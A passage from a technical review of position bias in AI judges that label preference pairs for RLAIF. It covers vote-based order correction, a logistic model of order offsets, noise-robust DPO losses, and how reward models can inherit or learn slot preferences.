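Knowing how many labels depend on response order is not enough to predict how much worse the policy will be, because label quality is a poor guide to the size of the effect on the policy. In the prompt experiment, a 2-point difference in agreement went with a 4-point difference in the win rate over the baseline (63 against 67 percent). Between PaLM 2 L and PaLM 2 XS, a 15-point difference in agreement went with only a 3-point difference in the win rate.

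Lee and colleagues also tested whether more judgments per pair would improve the labels. They sampled several rationales for each pair at temperatures above 0 and averaged the results. They did this in both orders, so 16 samples required 32 runs. Agreement with people fell from 78.0 percent with a single rationale at temperature 0 to 76.2 percent with averaged samples at temperature 0.3 and 72.8 percent at temperature 1. Every version used both orders, so these results don't measure the value of the second order.

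A language model also helped to choose the final policies. From each training run, Lee and colleagues took four high-scoring checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) and had a model compare their responses with the baseline's. They also read roughly a dozen examples themselves. They don't say whether they swapped the order of the two responses when the model compared them. A fixed order would probably have done little harm, since it would have helped or hurt all four checkpoints by a similar amount.

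### A vote across both orders

Judging each pair more than twice lets researchers discard labels that depend on order. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle*, Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 2 chat models as judges. The judge first answers the user's question. It then reads two responses, criticizes them using its own answer as a reference, and chooses the one it considers best for humanity. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters generates both responses.

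The judge became less sensitive to response order when it wrote its own answer first. The table shows the bias toward each option on questions from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. Bao and colleagues don't define these percentages precisely, but the figures appear to be shares of pairs in which the order decided the judge's choice.

| Judge | Without its own answer: toward A / toward B | With its own answer: toward A / toward B |
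|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82.3% / 4.3% | 63.7% / 3.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 51.2% / 8.4% | 43.3% / 9.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37.3% / 9.5% | 27.2% / 5.8% |

Larger judges were again less biased. All three judges favored the response shown first, whereas the PaLM 2 judges did not all favor the same position. Even the best combination, the 70B judge with its own answer as a reference, had a combined bias of 33 percent, so Bao and colleagues added a vote.

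Bao and colleagues have the judge compare each pair several times, showing each response in position A as often as in position B. The response with more votes wins, but they discard the pair if the margin is less than two votes. With six votes, a judge that always picks A gives each response three, so the pair is discarded. A score of 4 to 2 is enough to keep a pair, so some pairs remain even though order affected part of the vote.

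This filter removes a lot of data. Bao and colleagues started with 45,000 helpfulness questions, and after six votes on each pair they had 30,265 usable pairs from the 70B judge, 19,141 from the 13B judge and 17,399 from the 7B judge. Some of the loss came from formatting rather than order, because the 7B judge often gave answers in a format that the software couldn't read. Going from four votes to six raised the reward model's accuracy by 1.4 points for the 13B judge and by 0.4 points for the other two, while going to eight added nothing.

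Like a swap test, the vote doesn't detect content bias. With six votes from the 70B judge, the winning responses averaged 236 tokens and the losing ones 137, but the vote can't show whether the longer responses were better.

Bao and colleagues also trained reward models and policies without the vote, which comes closer than any other experiment here to a test of order correction in training. The effect was large. The full method's reward models, trained on labels from the 13B judge, had these accuracies against labels from GPT-4:

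| Dataset | With the vote | Without the vote | Policy comparisons: full method won / tied / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 81.5% | 63.8% | 52.4% / 33.9% / 13.7% |
| Helpfulness | 80.0% | 64.8% | 47.8% / 38.6% / 13.6% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 76.6% | 62.8% | 45.0% / 27.2% / 27.8% |

The losses of 14 to 18 points are much larger than the gains from extra votes, and the policies trained without the vote were also worse. But removing the vote meant that the judge no longer judged each pair repeatedly, the responses no longer appeared equally often in both slots, and close pairs stayed in the data. Any of these changes could have lowered label quality. A run with six votes in a single order and the same filter would have separated the effect of balancing the slots from the effects of repetition and filtering. In that run, a pair that the judge decided purely by slot would have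 received a 6 to 0 vote and stayed in the training data.

GPT-4 also judged the policy comparisons, and its judgments are sensitive to response order. This makes the exact win rates less certain, though it's unlikely to explain gaps as wide as those on the first two datasets.

### Labels without slots

Lee and colleagues also tested direct RLAIF, their name for the single-response scoring described earlier, which has no slots. The judge was PaLM 2 XS, which had chosen the same slot in both orders for 56 percent of pairs in the swap test.

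Evaluators preferred the directly scored policy to the baseline 74 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the policy trained using pairwise labels from PaLM 2 XS. The directly scored policy won 60 percent of head-to-head comparisons between the two. On helpfulness, direct scoring beat the baseline 66 percent of the time, even though the judge and the starting policy were the same model.

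Direct scoring removed both the response slots and the reward model, while the judge and the rest of the training setup stayed the same, so either change could explain the better summaries. Lee and colleagues think the improvement came from using the judge's scores directly and from avoiding "staleness", when a policy moves away from the kind of responses its reward model was trained on. Their explanation is at least as plausible as one based on order, particularly since the pairwise labels were already averaged over both orders. To separate the two explanations, they could have trained a reward model on the judge's single-response scores.

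Reinforcement learning from contrast distillation (RLCD), which Yang, Klein and colleagues introduced in 2023, labels pairs without a judge. The developer writes two versions of each prompt, one that encourages the desired quality and one that discourages it, and samples a response to each. RLCD automatically labels the response to the encouraging version as the winner. No model compares the two responses, so position bias can't affect the label. The label can still be wrong, because the encouraging prompt sometimes produces the worse response and the labeling step doesn't check for this.

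The table below summarizes the procedures.

| Method | Source of the responses | Label | Treatment of order | Test of its effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | One model, sampled twice | Soft, clamped if the judge reasoned first | None described | None |
| Kundu and colleagues, 2023 | One model, sampled twice | Soft, but hard for one reward model | None described | None |
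| RLCD, 2023 | Two opposed prompts | Set by the prompts | No slots | Not applicable |
| Lee and colleagues, pairwise, 2024 | Existing datasets | Soft | Both orders, averaged | None, since every run used averaging |
| Lee and colleagues, direct scoring, 2024 | The policy during training | Score from 1 to 10 | No slots | Only together with removing the reward model |
| Bao and colleagues, 2024 | One model, sampled twice | Majority vote | Balanced slots, close votes discarded | Only together with repetition and filtering |

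## When an order effect is random noise and when it is systematic error

The harm from a judge's preference for one slot depends on which responses tend to appear there. If the order is random, the preference adds noise to the labels but doesn't favor any kind of response. If a new model's responses always appear in the favored slot, the labels are biased toward that model. And if some responses gain more than others from appearing in that slot, some error remains even when the judge reads every pair in both orders.

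These results follow from a simple model, in which the judge chooses the first-shown response with probability

$$P(\text{first}) = \sigma(D+b).$$

$D$ is the log-odds that the judge would prefer that response on content alone, and $b$ is the order offset. The judge's content preference may itself be wrong, but only the error that the response's slot adds matters here.

Offsets of 1 or 2 are realistic. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) estimated offsets for 15 judges, ranging from −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat to +1.74 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Seven were at least 1 in absolute value. When two responses are evenly matched, a judge with an offset of 1 picks the first one 73 percent of the time, and a judge with an offset of 2 picks it 88 percent of the time.

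### Slots assigned at random

Suppose the judge prefers response $a$ to response $c$ by $D$ on content. With $a$ first, the judge picks $a$ with probability $\sigma(D+b)$. With $c$ first, it picks $c$ with probability $\sigma(-D+b)$, which leaves $\sigma(D-b)$ for $a$. If both orders are equally likely, the expected label for $a$ is

$$\tfrac12\big[\sigma(D+b)+\sigma(D-b)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big[\sigma(b+D)-\sigma(b-D)\big].$$

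The second form uses the fact that $\sigma(D-b) = 1-\sigma(b-D)$. Since $\sigma$ is an increasing function, the last bracket is positive exactly when $D$ is positive. The expected label therefore names the response that the judge prefers on content, however large the offset is and whichever slot it favors. But the margin shrinks:

| Gap $D$ | No offset | $b = 1$ | $b = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
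| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Cai and colleagues prove the same result and give the exact shrinkage. The label's distance from one half is multiplied by $(1-t^2)/(1-u^2t^2)$, where $t=\tanh(b/2)$ and $u=\tanh(D/2)$.

A reward model trained on these labels learns smaller gaps. At $D = 0.5$ and $b = 2$, the expected label of 0.55 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.21 instead of 0.5. If every gap shrank by the same factor, this would affect the policy in the same way as raising $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and a developer could undo it by tuning $\beta$.

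The shrinkage isn't quite uniform, though. Suppose three responses have content scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the offset is 2. The expected labels put the top response 0.45 ahead of the middle one and the middle one 0.45 ahead of the bottom one. Those gaps add up to 0.90, but the labels put the top response 1.05 ahead of the bottom one. No set of single scores can reproduce all three gaps, so a scalar reward model can only approximate them. Cai and colleagues show that an offset makes this mismatch almost unavoidable, but they also point out that it can be small. Among close responses, the gaps in the labels are almost a rescaled version of the correct ones.

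If a judge always gives its more probable answer, presentation order decides the label of every pair with $|D|$ below $|b|$. Assigning the two responses to slots at random then makes each of those labels a coin flip.

Xu and colleagues' data show that a large offset can do little harm. Their judges compared 30 answers to a factual question, five of them fully correct, and read every pair in both orders. The offset was 1.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.36 for Claude Opus 4.8. For both judges, a ranking model with no term for order still placed all five correct answers at the top. The test was easy because a clear gap separated the correct answers from the rest. Opus 4.8 also judged only one set of 30.

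### Two samples from one model are already in random order

The order of two responses can be random even if nobody shuffles them. Suppose a script samples two responses to a prompt from the same model, independently and with the same settings, and always puts the first sample at (A). If the model writes response $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, the chance of getting $a$ at (A) and $c$ at (B) is $\pi(a)\pi(c)$. The reverse order has the same probability, so the samples are exchangeable, meaning that given the two texts, each order was equally likely.

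In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues sampled both responses from one fine-tuned model. If the samples were independent and no later step sorted them, a constant preference for (A) or (B) weakened the harmlessness labels but didn't push them toward any kind of response. The same holds for Kundu and colleagues, whose chatbot answered each question twice. This is an inference from the published descriptions, but it suggests that judging in a single order is much less harmful than it first appears.

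With labels clamped at 60 percent, a response that the judge prefers in both orders gets 0.6 each time. If the judge's preference flips with the order, each response gets 0.6 in one order and 0.4 in the other, which averages to 0.5.

Any single label can still be wrong. Most pairs of texts appear only once in a training set, so the errors cancel across pairs that share a feature rather than within each pair. For example, if some etiquette answers mention dress and others don't, the ones that do will be at (A) about as often as at (B), so the offset will help them about as often as it hurts them.

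Xia and colleagues use the same symmetry. Their framework assumes that the two responses are independent draws, so one of their formulas for the judge's bias doesn't depend on which response comes first. They call position bias a systematic difference, and it can still be one when the order is random, because randomizing the order leaves a systematic error in the size of the margin, though not in its direction.

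*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) describes RLAIF comparisons as always being between answers from the same model. That is true of *Constitutional AI* but not of every pipeline, since Lee and colleagues' summaries often came from different models. Even with a single model, several ordinary choices break the symmetry:

- sampling the second response at a higher temperature
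- letting the model see its first response before it writes the second
- sorting the pair by length or by an earlier score
- keeping the previous round's winner in the first slot

If pairs are exchangeable, meaning neither slot is more likely to hold the better response, a developer can check for an offset without collecting extra judgments. The first slot should win about half the time if there is no offset. With 182,831 labels, the number in *Constitutional AI*, chance would typically move that share by only about 0.1 percentage points, so even a 51 percent share would point to an offset. The check would miss offsets that cancel out because they favor the first slot on some prompts and the second on others.

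### Slots tied to a source

Suppose a developer compares a new model with a baseline and always shows the new model's response first. The expected label is $\sigma(D+b)$ on every pair, and no pairs in the opposite order counteract the offset. If the baseline's response is better by 0.5 and the offset is 1, the new model's response gets an expected label of 0.62 when it should get 0.38. The preference is reversed in this way whenever the baseline's response is better by less than $b$. Collecting more labels reduces the random error in the estimate but doesn't remove this bias.

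The labels themselves can't reveal the problem. A judge with an offset of 1 and a judge with no offset that likes the new model's responses 1 more on content would produce the same labels. Cai and colleagues work out exactly when the two explanations can be separated. The comparisons must contain a loop around which the offsets don't cancel. For example, suppose the judge reads A before B, B before C, and C before A. The three log-odds add up to

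$$(s_A-s_B+b)+(s_B-s_C+b)+(s_C-s_A+b)=3b,$$

so the offset can be estimated even though no pair appears in both orders. A pair that does appear in both orders is the shortest such loop. When the new model always goes first, the offsets cancel around every loop. And a typical preference dataset has only one pair per prompt, judged once, so it has no loops at all.

If one model's response goes first more often than the other's, but not always, position bias shifts the average label by part of the full offset. Suppose the new model goes first on 75 percent of pairs and the offset is 1 in log-odds. Evenly matched responses then get an average label of 0.62 in the new model's favor, which corresponds to a log-odds of 0.47, nearly half the offset.

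Cai and colleagues tested unbalanced ordering on three sets of human preferences, using five judges that were sensitive to order. With only 5 percent of the pairs swapped, a model that ignored order became markedly worse at predicting held-out human choices, while versions with a term for order stayed stable. The experiment ranked chatbots and did not train any, but a reward model with no term for position also can't account for order.

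Real datasets can have this problem without anyone intending it. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset with human labels, found that annotators preferred the second response more often than the first, by 5.1 percentage points. The paper suggests that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators may have favored whichever response they read last. The share of wins alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

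The 46.2-point change in RRM-7B's score in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* probably involved the same kind of imbalance, with most of the better responses in one slot in the benchmark's original order. If they had been split evenly, reordering the pairs would have left the average score about the same, even for a heavily biased model.

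A scalar reward model's input doesn't include which source wrote a response, but the model can still learn to reward features typical of a source, such as greater length.

### Gains that differ between responses

So far the first slot has added the same amount to every response. Suppose instead that response $a$ gains $b_a$ from going first and response $c$ gains $b_c$. With $a$ first, the log-odds for $a$ are $D+b_a$. With $c$ first, they are $D-b_c$. The average over both orders is

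$$\tfrac12\big[(D+b_a)+(D-b_c)\big] = D+\tfrac12(b_a-b_c).$$

Averaging the log-odds over both orders removes the offset exactly if the two responses gain equally from going first. Otherwise, half the difference between their gains remains, in favor of the response that gains more.

A swap test can't detect whether the first slot helps one answer more than the other, because it gives two numbers for three unknowns: the judge's preference on content and each answer's gain from the first slot. In the invented etiquette example, the log-odds for the answer shown first are 0.41 when that is the bowing answer and 0.85 when it is the handshake answer. If both answers gain 0.63 from the first slot, the judge prefers the handshake answer by 0.22 on content. If the bowing answer gains 0.23 and the handshake answer gains 1.03, the readings are the same, but the judge prefers the bowing answer by 0.18.

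After averaging, each response in effect has a fixed bonus of half its gain. Xu and colleagues, who studied a bonus for elaborate wording, prove that comparisons alone can't separate such a bonus from quality. Across 48 sets of comparisons, changing the assumed size of the bonus didn't affect how well their model fit the data, because the quality scores could always adjust to compensate. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help, but showing the judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same content did, because any preference between them had to come from the wording or the slot.

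A third response to the same prompt would be enough to work out how much each response gains from being in the first slot. This takes six judgments per prompt, because each of the three pairs is judged in both orders. Each judgment gives the log-odds that the judge prefers the response shown first. Adding the two log-odds for a pair cancels the quality scores and leaves the sum of the two responses' gains. The three sums, $b_a+b_c$, $b_a+b_d$ and $b_c+b_d$, can then be solved for each gain. This assumes that a response's gain is the same whatever it is compared with, and that the second slot adds nothing to a response's score.

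It's unclear how large these differences are. An answer that opens with a confident summary might gain more from being read first than one that builds up slowly, but that is a guess. Cai and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both fit one offset per judge, so their estimates can't show whether the offset differs between responses. Shi and colleagues found that the direction of the bias changes between tasks, but that doesn't show it either, because an offset that varies by prompt and is the same for both responses still cancels when the developer averages the log-odds over both orders.

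### How many extra labels the noise costs

When slots are random and gains are equal, more labels can make up for the order effect. Suppose that a share $q$ of pairs is order-decided and that the judge's other labels favor responses with some good feature with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$. Order-decided labels favor them half the time, so the overall probability is

$$(1-q)\left(\tfrac12+\delta\right)+\tfrac{q}{2}=\tfrac12+(1-q)\,\delta.$$

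The signal has shrunk by a factor of $1-q$. The random error in a share estimated from $n$ labels is about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ when $\delta$ is small. Keeping the ratio of signal to error the same therefore takes

$$\frac{1}{(1-q)^2}$$

times as many labels. At the 18 and 56 percent rates that Lee and colleagues measured for their largest and smallest judges, the factor is about 1.5 and 5.2. Lee and colleagues averaged over both orders, so these factors describe what single-order labels from those judges would have cost, not what they paid.

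Nobody has published how often the order of the responses decided the judge's label in *Constitutional AI*. If order decided 18 percent of the 182,831 labels, they would have been about as useful as 123,000 labels unaffected by order, and at 56 percent, about as useful as 35,000.

The formula assumes hard labels from one run per pair, randomly assigned slots and a weak signal. With a strong signal, clean labels have less random error, so the noise has a larger relative effect. If the clean labels favored the feature 90 percent of the time, the factors would be about 2.4 and 12.6.

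The formula also assumes that the pairs decided by order would otherwise have been as informative as the rest, so it probably overstates the harm from position bias. Most of these pairs are close, and a label on a close pair provides little information. If the two responses were exactly equal, the label would have been random anyway, and position bias would have lost no information.

The factor is a square because the coin-flip labels stay in the data and add noise. A developer who could identify and remove them would need only $1/(1-q)$ times as many pairs, or 1.2 and 2.3 times.

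Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, reached the same scaling for a trained policy. They assume that chance flips each label with probability $\varepsilon$, and they propose a loss that corrects for this. Their bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one grows as

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of policy parameters. Half of all coin-flip labels are right by luck, so $\varepsilon = q/2$, and keeping the bound fixed again takes $1/(1-q)^2$ times as many labels. The proof covers a simplified type of policy and gives an upper limit, so it supports the scaling but not the exact factors.

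### Order effects as label noise

Theorists classify label noise by what the chance of a flip depends on. Under symmetric noise, every label has the same chance. Under class-conditional noise, the chance depends on the true label, and under instance-dependent noise it depends on the example. The most general type lets it depend on both. If the judge's content preference counts as the true label and the pair of texts as the example, order effects fit in as follows:

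| Situation | Direction of the flips | Type of noise | When the expected label names the wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slots, equal gains | Both ways at the same rate | Instance-dependent | Never |
| New model always first, $b>0$ | Only toward the new model | Instance- and label-dependent | When the baseline leads by less than $b$ |
| Log-odds averaged over both orders, unequal gains | Only toward the response that gains more | Instance- and label-dependent | When the other response leads by less than half the difference in gains |

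Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved that instance-dependent noise leaves the best possible classifier unchanged if every flip rate is below one half. Randomly assigned slots with an offset of 2 meet this condition, since the implied flip rate is 29 percent for evenly matched responses and falls to 10 percent at a gap of 3. The paper also shows that noise preserves the ranking of examples when it is highest on the closest calls, as it is here. Both guarantees require plenty of data and a model flexible enough to fit it. They also fail for a judge that always gives its more probable answer, because the flip rate is exactly one half on the pairs it decides by order. A reward model can learn about those pairs only by generalizing from others.

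Error is harder to remove when flips depend on both the example and the label. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, proved that without clean samples or strong assumptions, some error remains in proportion to the average noise rate. For an AI judge, clean samples would be labels from people or from a procedure without the order effect.

### Losses designed for noisy labels

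Several training losses try to compensate for flipped labels. Let $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ be the ordinary DPO loss for a label that says $w$ beat $l$. Conservative DPO (cDPO) mixes in the opposite label, while robust DPO (rDPO), the loss that Chowdhury and colleagues propose, subtracts it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l)+\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

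Averaged over random flips, the rDPO loss equals the loss on clean labels. The two terms for the opposite label cancel, and the remaining terms sum to $[(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2]/(1-2\varepsilon)=1$ times the clean loss.

The two losses have opposite effects on the margin. Suppose clean labels would favor a response 80 percent of the time and chance flips 28 percent of them, the rate that corresponds to 56 percent order-decided pairs. Each combination would lead to this reward gap:

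| Labels and loss | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| Clean labels, DPO | 1.39 |
| Noisy labels, DPO | 0.54 |
| Noisy labels, cDPO | 0.23 |
| Noisy labels, rDPO | 1.39 |

Random order effects shrink the margin, and cDPO shrinks it further. cDPO can still help by keeping the policy from fitting individual wrong labels too closely. rDPO restores the margin, but only if the developer knows the flip rate and the rate is the same for every pair. Order effects don't meet the second condition because they flip labels more often on close pairs.

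When a response's slot depends on its source, rDPO makes the error worse because it assumes that most labels are correct. In the earlier example, the new model's response had a label of 0.62 when it should have had 0.38. With the flip rate set to 20 percent, rDPO would treat 0.62 as a weakened version of 0.70 and train toward 0.70.

Experiments with artificial flips suggest that these losses help but don't fully solve the problem. *CompassDPO* (2026) randomly flipped up to 30 percent of the labels in a safety dataset, a range that includes the 9 and 28 percent implied by Lee and colleagues' judges. The paper's own method did best, while cDPO and rDPO slowed the decline in performance but still got noticeably worse at the higher rates.

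*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also tested flips that depended on response features, which are closer to the systematic kind. In its simulations, rDPO's relative error was 0.026 higher than the paper's own method with random flips and 0.030 higher with feature-dependent ones. The paper tuned every method on clean validation data, which a developer who relies entirely on AI labels wouldn't have. Neither comparison made its flips depend on slot.

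### Whether order matters more as training goes on

Pairs decided by order may become more common during training, though this is an inference, not a measured result. Reinforcement learning makes high-reward responses more probable, so two samples from a trained policy are likely to be more similar than two from the starting model. The gaps between them would then be smaller, while the judge's offset might stay the same.

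As a rough calculation, suppose the judge always gives its more probable verdict, its offset is 1, and the gaps follow a normal distribution around zero. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 2, order decides the verdict for 38 percent of pairs. The share rises to 68 percent with a standard deviation of 1, and to 95 percent with 0.5.

This could happen only if the judge keeps labeling new samples from the policy, which it doesn't do in *Constitutional AI*. A developer could also counteract the effect by sampling at a higher temperature or choosing pairs that differ more.

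Having more pairs decided by order wouldn't necessarily do much harm, since choosing the worse of two nearly equal responses makes little difference. But the labels would be least informative late in training, when the remaining differences between responses are small. Differences in how much each response gains from being shown first could also matter more by then. The resulting error is half the difference in gains, which is minor next to a large quality gap but can reverse a small one, unless the gains become more similar as the responses do.

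## What reward models learn from order-dependent labels

A scalar reward model scores a response without information about which response the judge read first, so it cannot learn to favor the first one. It can learn only the features that the favored responses had in common. A pairwise reward model reads two responses in order, so it can learn to favor one position. Tests have found such preferences in several pairwise reward models, but no published experiment traces one to an AI judge's labels.

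### What reaches a scalar reward model

Suppose a judge reads the bowing answer first and gives it a probability of 0.60. The reward model's training example contains the prompt, the two answers and the 0.60 for the bowing answer. If the judge had read the bowing answer second and still given it 0.60, the training example would be the same. Exchanging $y_1$ and $y_2$ in the soft-label loss turns $\Delta$ into $-\Delta$ and $p$ into $1-p$, which leaves the loss unchanged because $1-\sigma(\Delta)=\sigma(-\Delta)$. The reward model has no variable that could represent the judge's preference for a slot, however strong that preference is.

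The judge's slot preference can still change which texts get high labels, and the reward model generalizes from those texts. Suppose a new model uses bulleted lists in 80 percent of its answers and a baseline uses them in 30 percent. The judge rates every pair as evenly matched on content, and its offset toward the first slot is 1. In pairs where only one answer has a list, that answer comes from the new model 90 percent of the time. If the new model's answers always go first, the answers with lists in those pairs get an average label of 0.69. A reward model that could detect only lists would learn a bonus of 0.78 for them. With random slots, the average label would be 0.50 and the bonus would be zero.

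This bonus for lists would be hard to recognize as a position effect, because anyone inspecting the reward model would see a preference for lists. Randomizing the order of the answers wouldn't prevent the bonus if answers with lists gained more than other answers from being shown first.

A large reward model can also memorize individual labels, including wrong ones. Memorizing wrong labels would distort the rewards for the texts they cover and for close copies of those texts, but it wouldn't teach the model a rule about slots.

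### Reward model accuracy in the RLAIF study

If order effects mostly cancel across pairs, a reward model could be more accurate than the judge that labeled its data. The judge decides some pairs by the order of the responses, but on average the labels for those pairs favor neither response by much. The reward model can learn what good responses look like from the other pairs and apply that to every pair.

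Lee and colleagues trained their reward models from PaLM 2 XS and measured accuracy on held-out human preferences. The last column below is the reward model's accuracy minus the judge's agreement with people.

| Task | Judge | Judge's agreement with people | Reward model's accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | PaLM 2 XS, with reasoning | 62.7% | 66.4% | +3.7 |
| Summaries | PaLM 2 L, with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | −3.8 |
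| Summaries | PaLM 2 L, simple prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | +1.8 |
| Helpfulness | PaLM 2 L | 69.1% | 67.8% | −1.3 |
| Harmlessness | PaLM 2 L | 72.1% | 69.7% | −2.4 |

The top two rows fit the idea that order effects cancel. PaLM 2 XS picked the same slot in both orders on 56 percent of pairs, and the reward model trained on its labels was more accurate than PaLM 2 XS itself. PaLM 2 L picked the same slot on only 18 percent of pairs, and its reward model was less accurate than PaLM 2 L.

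But the two accuracy columns come from different test sets. For summaries, Lee and colleagues measured the judges on pairs from the training data where annotators strongly preferred one summary. They don't mention such a filter for the held-out pairs used to test the reward models. If those pairs included close calls, they were harder to label correctly. That difference could account for all of PaLM 2 L's apparent loss, and the table would understate PaLM 2 XS's gain. Lee and colleagues didn't filter the dialogue pairs by confidence, and the losses there are smaller, which gives this explanation some support.

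A harder test doesn't obviously explain why the two summary reward models scored so close together. The judges scored 28.0 and 12.7 points above chance, a ratio of 2.2, while their reward models scored 24.2 and 16.4 points above chance, a ratio of 1.5. A test that shrank every score toward 50 percent by the same factor would have left the ratio unchanged, but a real test may not shrink scores evenly. Another possible explanation is that both reward models started from the same copy of PaLM 2 XS, which Lee and colleagues had already fine-tuned to write summaries, so they shared some knowledge that didn't come from either judge. The starting point did affect accuracy, which with PaLM 2 L's labels was 74.2 percent from that copy and 73.0 percent from PaLM 2 XS without the summary training.

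The third row is a further reason for caution. With a prompt that only asked which summary was better, PaLM 2 L also produced a reward model more accurate than itself. Lee and colleagues ran their swap test only with the other prompt, so we don't know how often order decided these labels. The gain may instead come from the judge's probabilities, which are less extreme without written reasoning and so contain more information about how close each pair was.

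Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs correlates with its usefulness but may not reflect it well. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained with the model with 74.2 percent accuracy to the one trained with the model with 77.9 percent accuracy.

Scoring the judges and the reward models on the same held-out pairs would settle whether the reward models improved on their judges. It wouldn't show how uncorrected labels affect reward models, because every label in this experiment was averaged over both orders.

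### When a pairwise model has a reason to learn the slot

For a pairwise reward model, it matters whether the developer shuffles the responses before or after the judge labels them. Suppose the judge's offset is 1, the pairs are evenly matched, and the judge receives them in random order. If the reward model receives each pair in the same order as the judge, the first response has an average label of 0.73. A model that always predicts 0.50 has a loss of 0.69, while one that adds 1 to the log-odds of the first response has a loss of 0.58. Training therefore pushes the reward model to copy the judge's offset, even though the order was random.

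If the developer shuffles again after labeling, the response in the reward model's first slot was equally likely to have been first or second for the judge. The average label for that slot is then 0.50, so the reward model can no longer lower its loss by copying the judge's offset. The same labels are still wrong, but the errors are now associated with particular texts, as they are for a scalar model.

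In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained a pairwise judge on GPT-4's scores for 100,000 pairs of answers and found that it preferred the first answer. GPT-4 also favored the first answer in tests from the same year, so the judge may have learned the preference from GPT-4's scores. The experiment can't confirm this, because the judge's base model may have already had the same preference. To counter the bias, they swapped the two answers in training examples along with their scores, which breaks the link between position and label as a second shuffle would.

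### A slot preference learned without biased labels

A pairwise model can acquire a large offset even when its labels don't depend on slot. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) documents a case in detail. Kirin trained a small network, the evaluator, to predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. The evaluator takes as input the activations of a frozen language model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, as it processes each reply. Kirin trained the evaluator on 50,000 human-labeled pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with the order of the replies swapped at random.

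The first version of the paper tested the evaluator with the preferred reply always first and reported an accuracy of 95.2 percent. For the November 2026 version, Kirin scored all 8,552 test pairs in both orders:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Preferred reply always first | 94.9% |
| Preferred reply always second | 19.2% |
| Scores combined over both orders | 64.7% |

On 75.8 percent of pairs, the evaluator picked the reply shown first, even when the order was swapped. The other figures imply that it picked the preferred reply both times on about 19 percent of pairs and the rejected reply both times on about 5 percent. It almost never picked the reply shown second both times.

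Splitting the scores into content and order parts led to the same conclusion. The order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part, and its mean was 1.26 in favor of the first reply. The first version had checked 100 pairs for order effects, but only by correlating the scores from the two orders, which can't reveal a constant offset. That correlation was −0.94.

Kirin had saved the evaluator after each of its five passes through the training data, so the paper can show how the offset changed:

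| Passes through the data | Accuracy, preferred reply first | Accuracy, both orders combined | Order offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

The evaluator's ability to judge content barely changed after the first pass. The offset grew, shrank and disappeared, and fixed-order accuracy rose and fell with it. Kirin originally reported the evaluator from the second pass, which scored highest on the fixed-order test because it had the strongest preference for the first slot. The original paper credited this peak to a learning-rate schedule that happened to stop training at the right time, but Kirin has since withdrawn that explanation.

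Because the order was random, training penalized the offset. After the second pass, the evaluator would have been right on only 57.1 percent of test pairs in random order, compared with 64.7 percent when its scores combined both orders. By the fourth pass, this gap had almost disappeared. Randomization therefore worked in the end, but a developer who stops training early, or who chooses a checkpoint using a test with a fixed order, can still end up with a heavily biased model.

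Kirin also tried a pairwise network that cannot have an offset. Its score is $\tfrac12[g(A,B)-g(B,A)]$, where $g$ is the output of a network that reads both replies, so swapping the replies only reverses the score's sign. This network reached 65.6 percent accuracy on a different set of held-out pairs, while one that scored each reply separately reached 64.9 percent. The difference is 0.7 points (95 percent interval 0.0 to 1.4), so it's unclear whether reading the replies together helped.

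The experiment used human labels, so it doesn't show how AI labels would affect an evaluator. The random swaps made the labels independent of slot, so the evaluator didn't copy its slot preference from a judge. A slot preference in a reward model trained on AI labels therefore doesn't prove that the model copied it from the judge. If the labels had contained a judge's offset and the evaluator had received the pairs in the judge's order, I would expect the offset to persist, because it would have lowered the loss, but nobody has run that experiment. Kirin's result also comes from a single training run of a very small network, and the paper doesn't explain why the offset appeared.

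### Order tests on larger pairwise models

Much larger pairwise reward models can have the same problem. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested five of them on six benchmarks. Each model judged every benchmark in one fixed order, in the reverse order, and with the order of each pair chosen at random. The table gives accuracy on PPE-IFEval, which tests whether responses follow precise instructions. The last column is the gap between a model's best and worst result, averaged over all six benchmarks.

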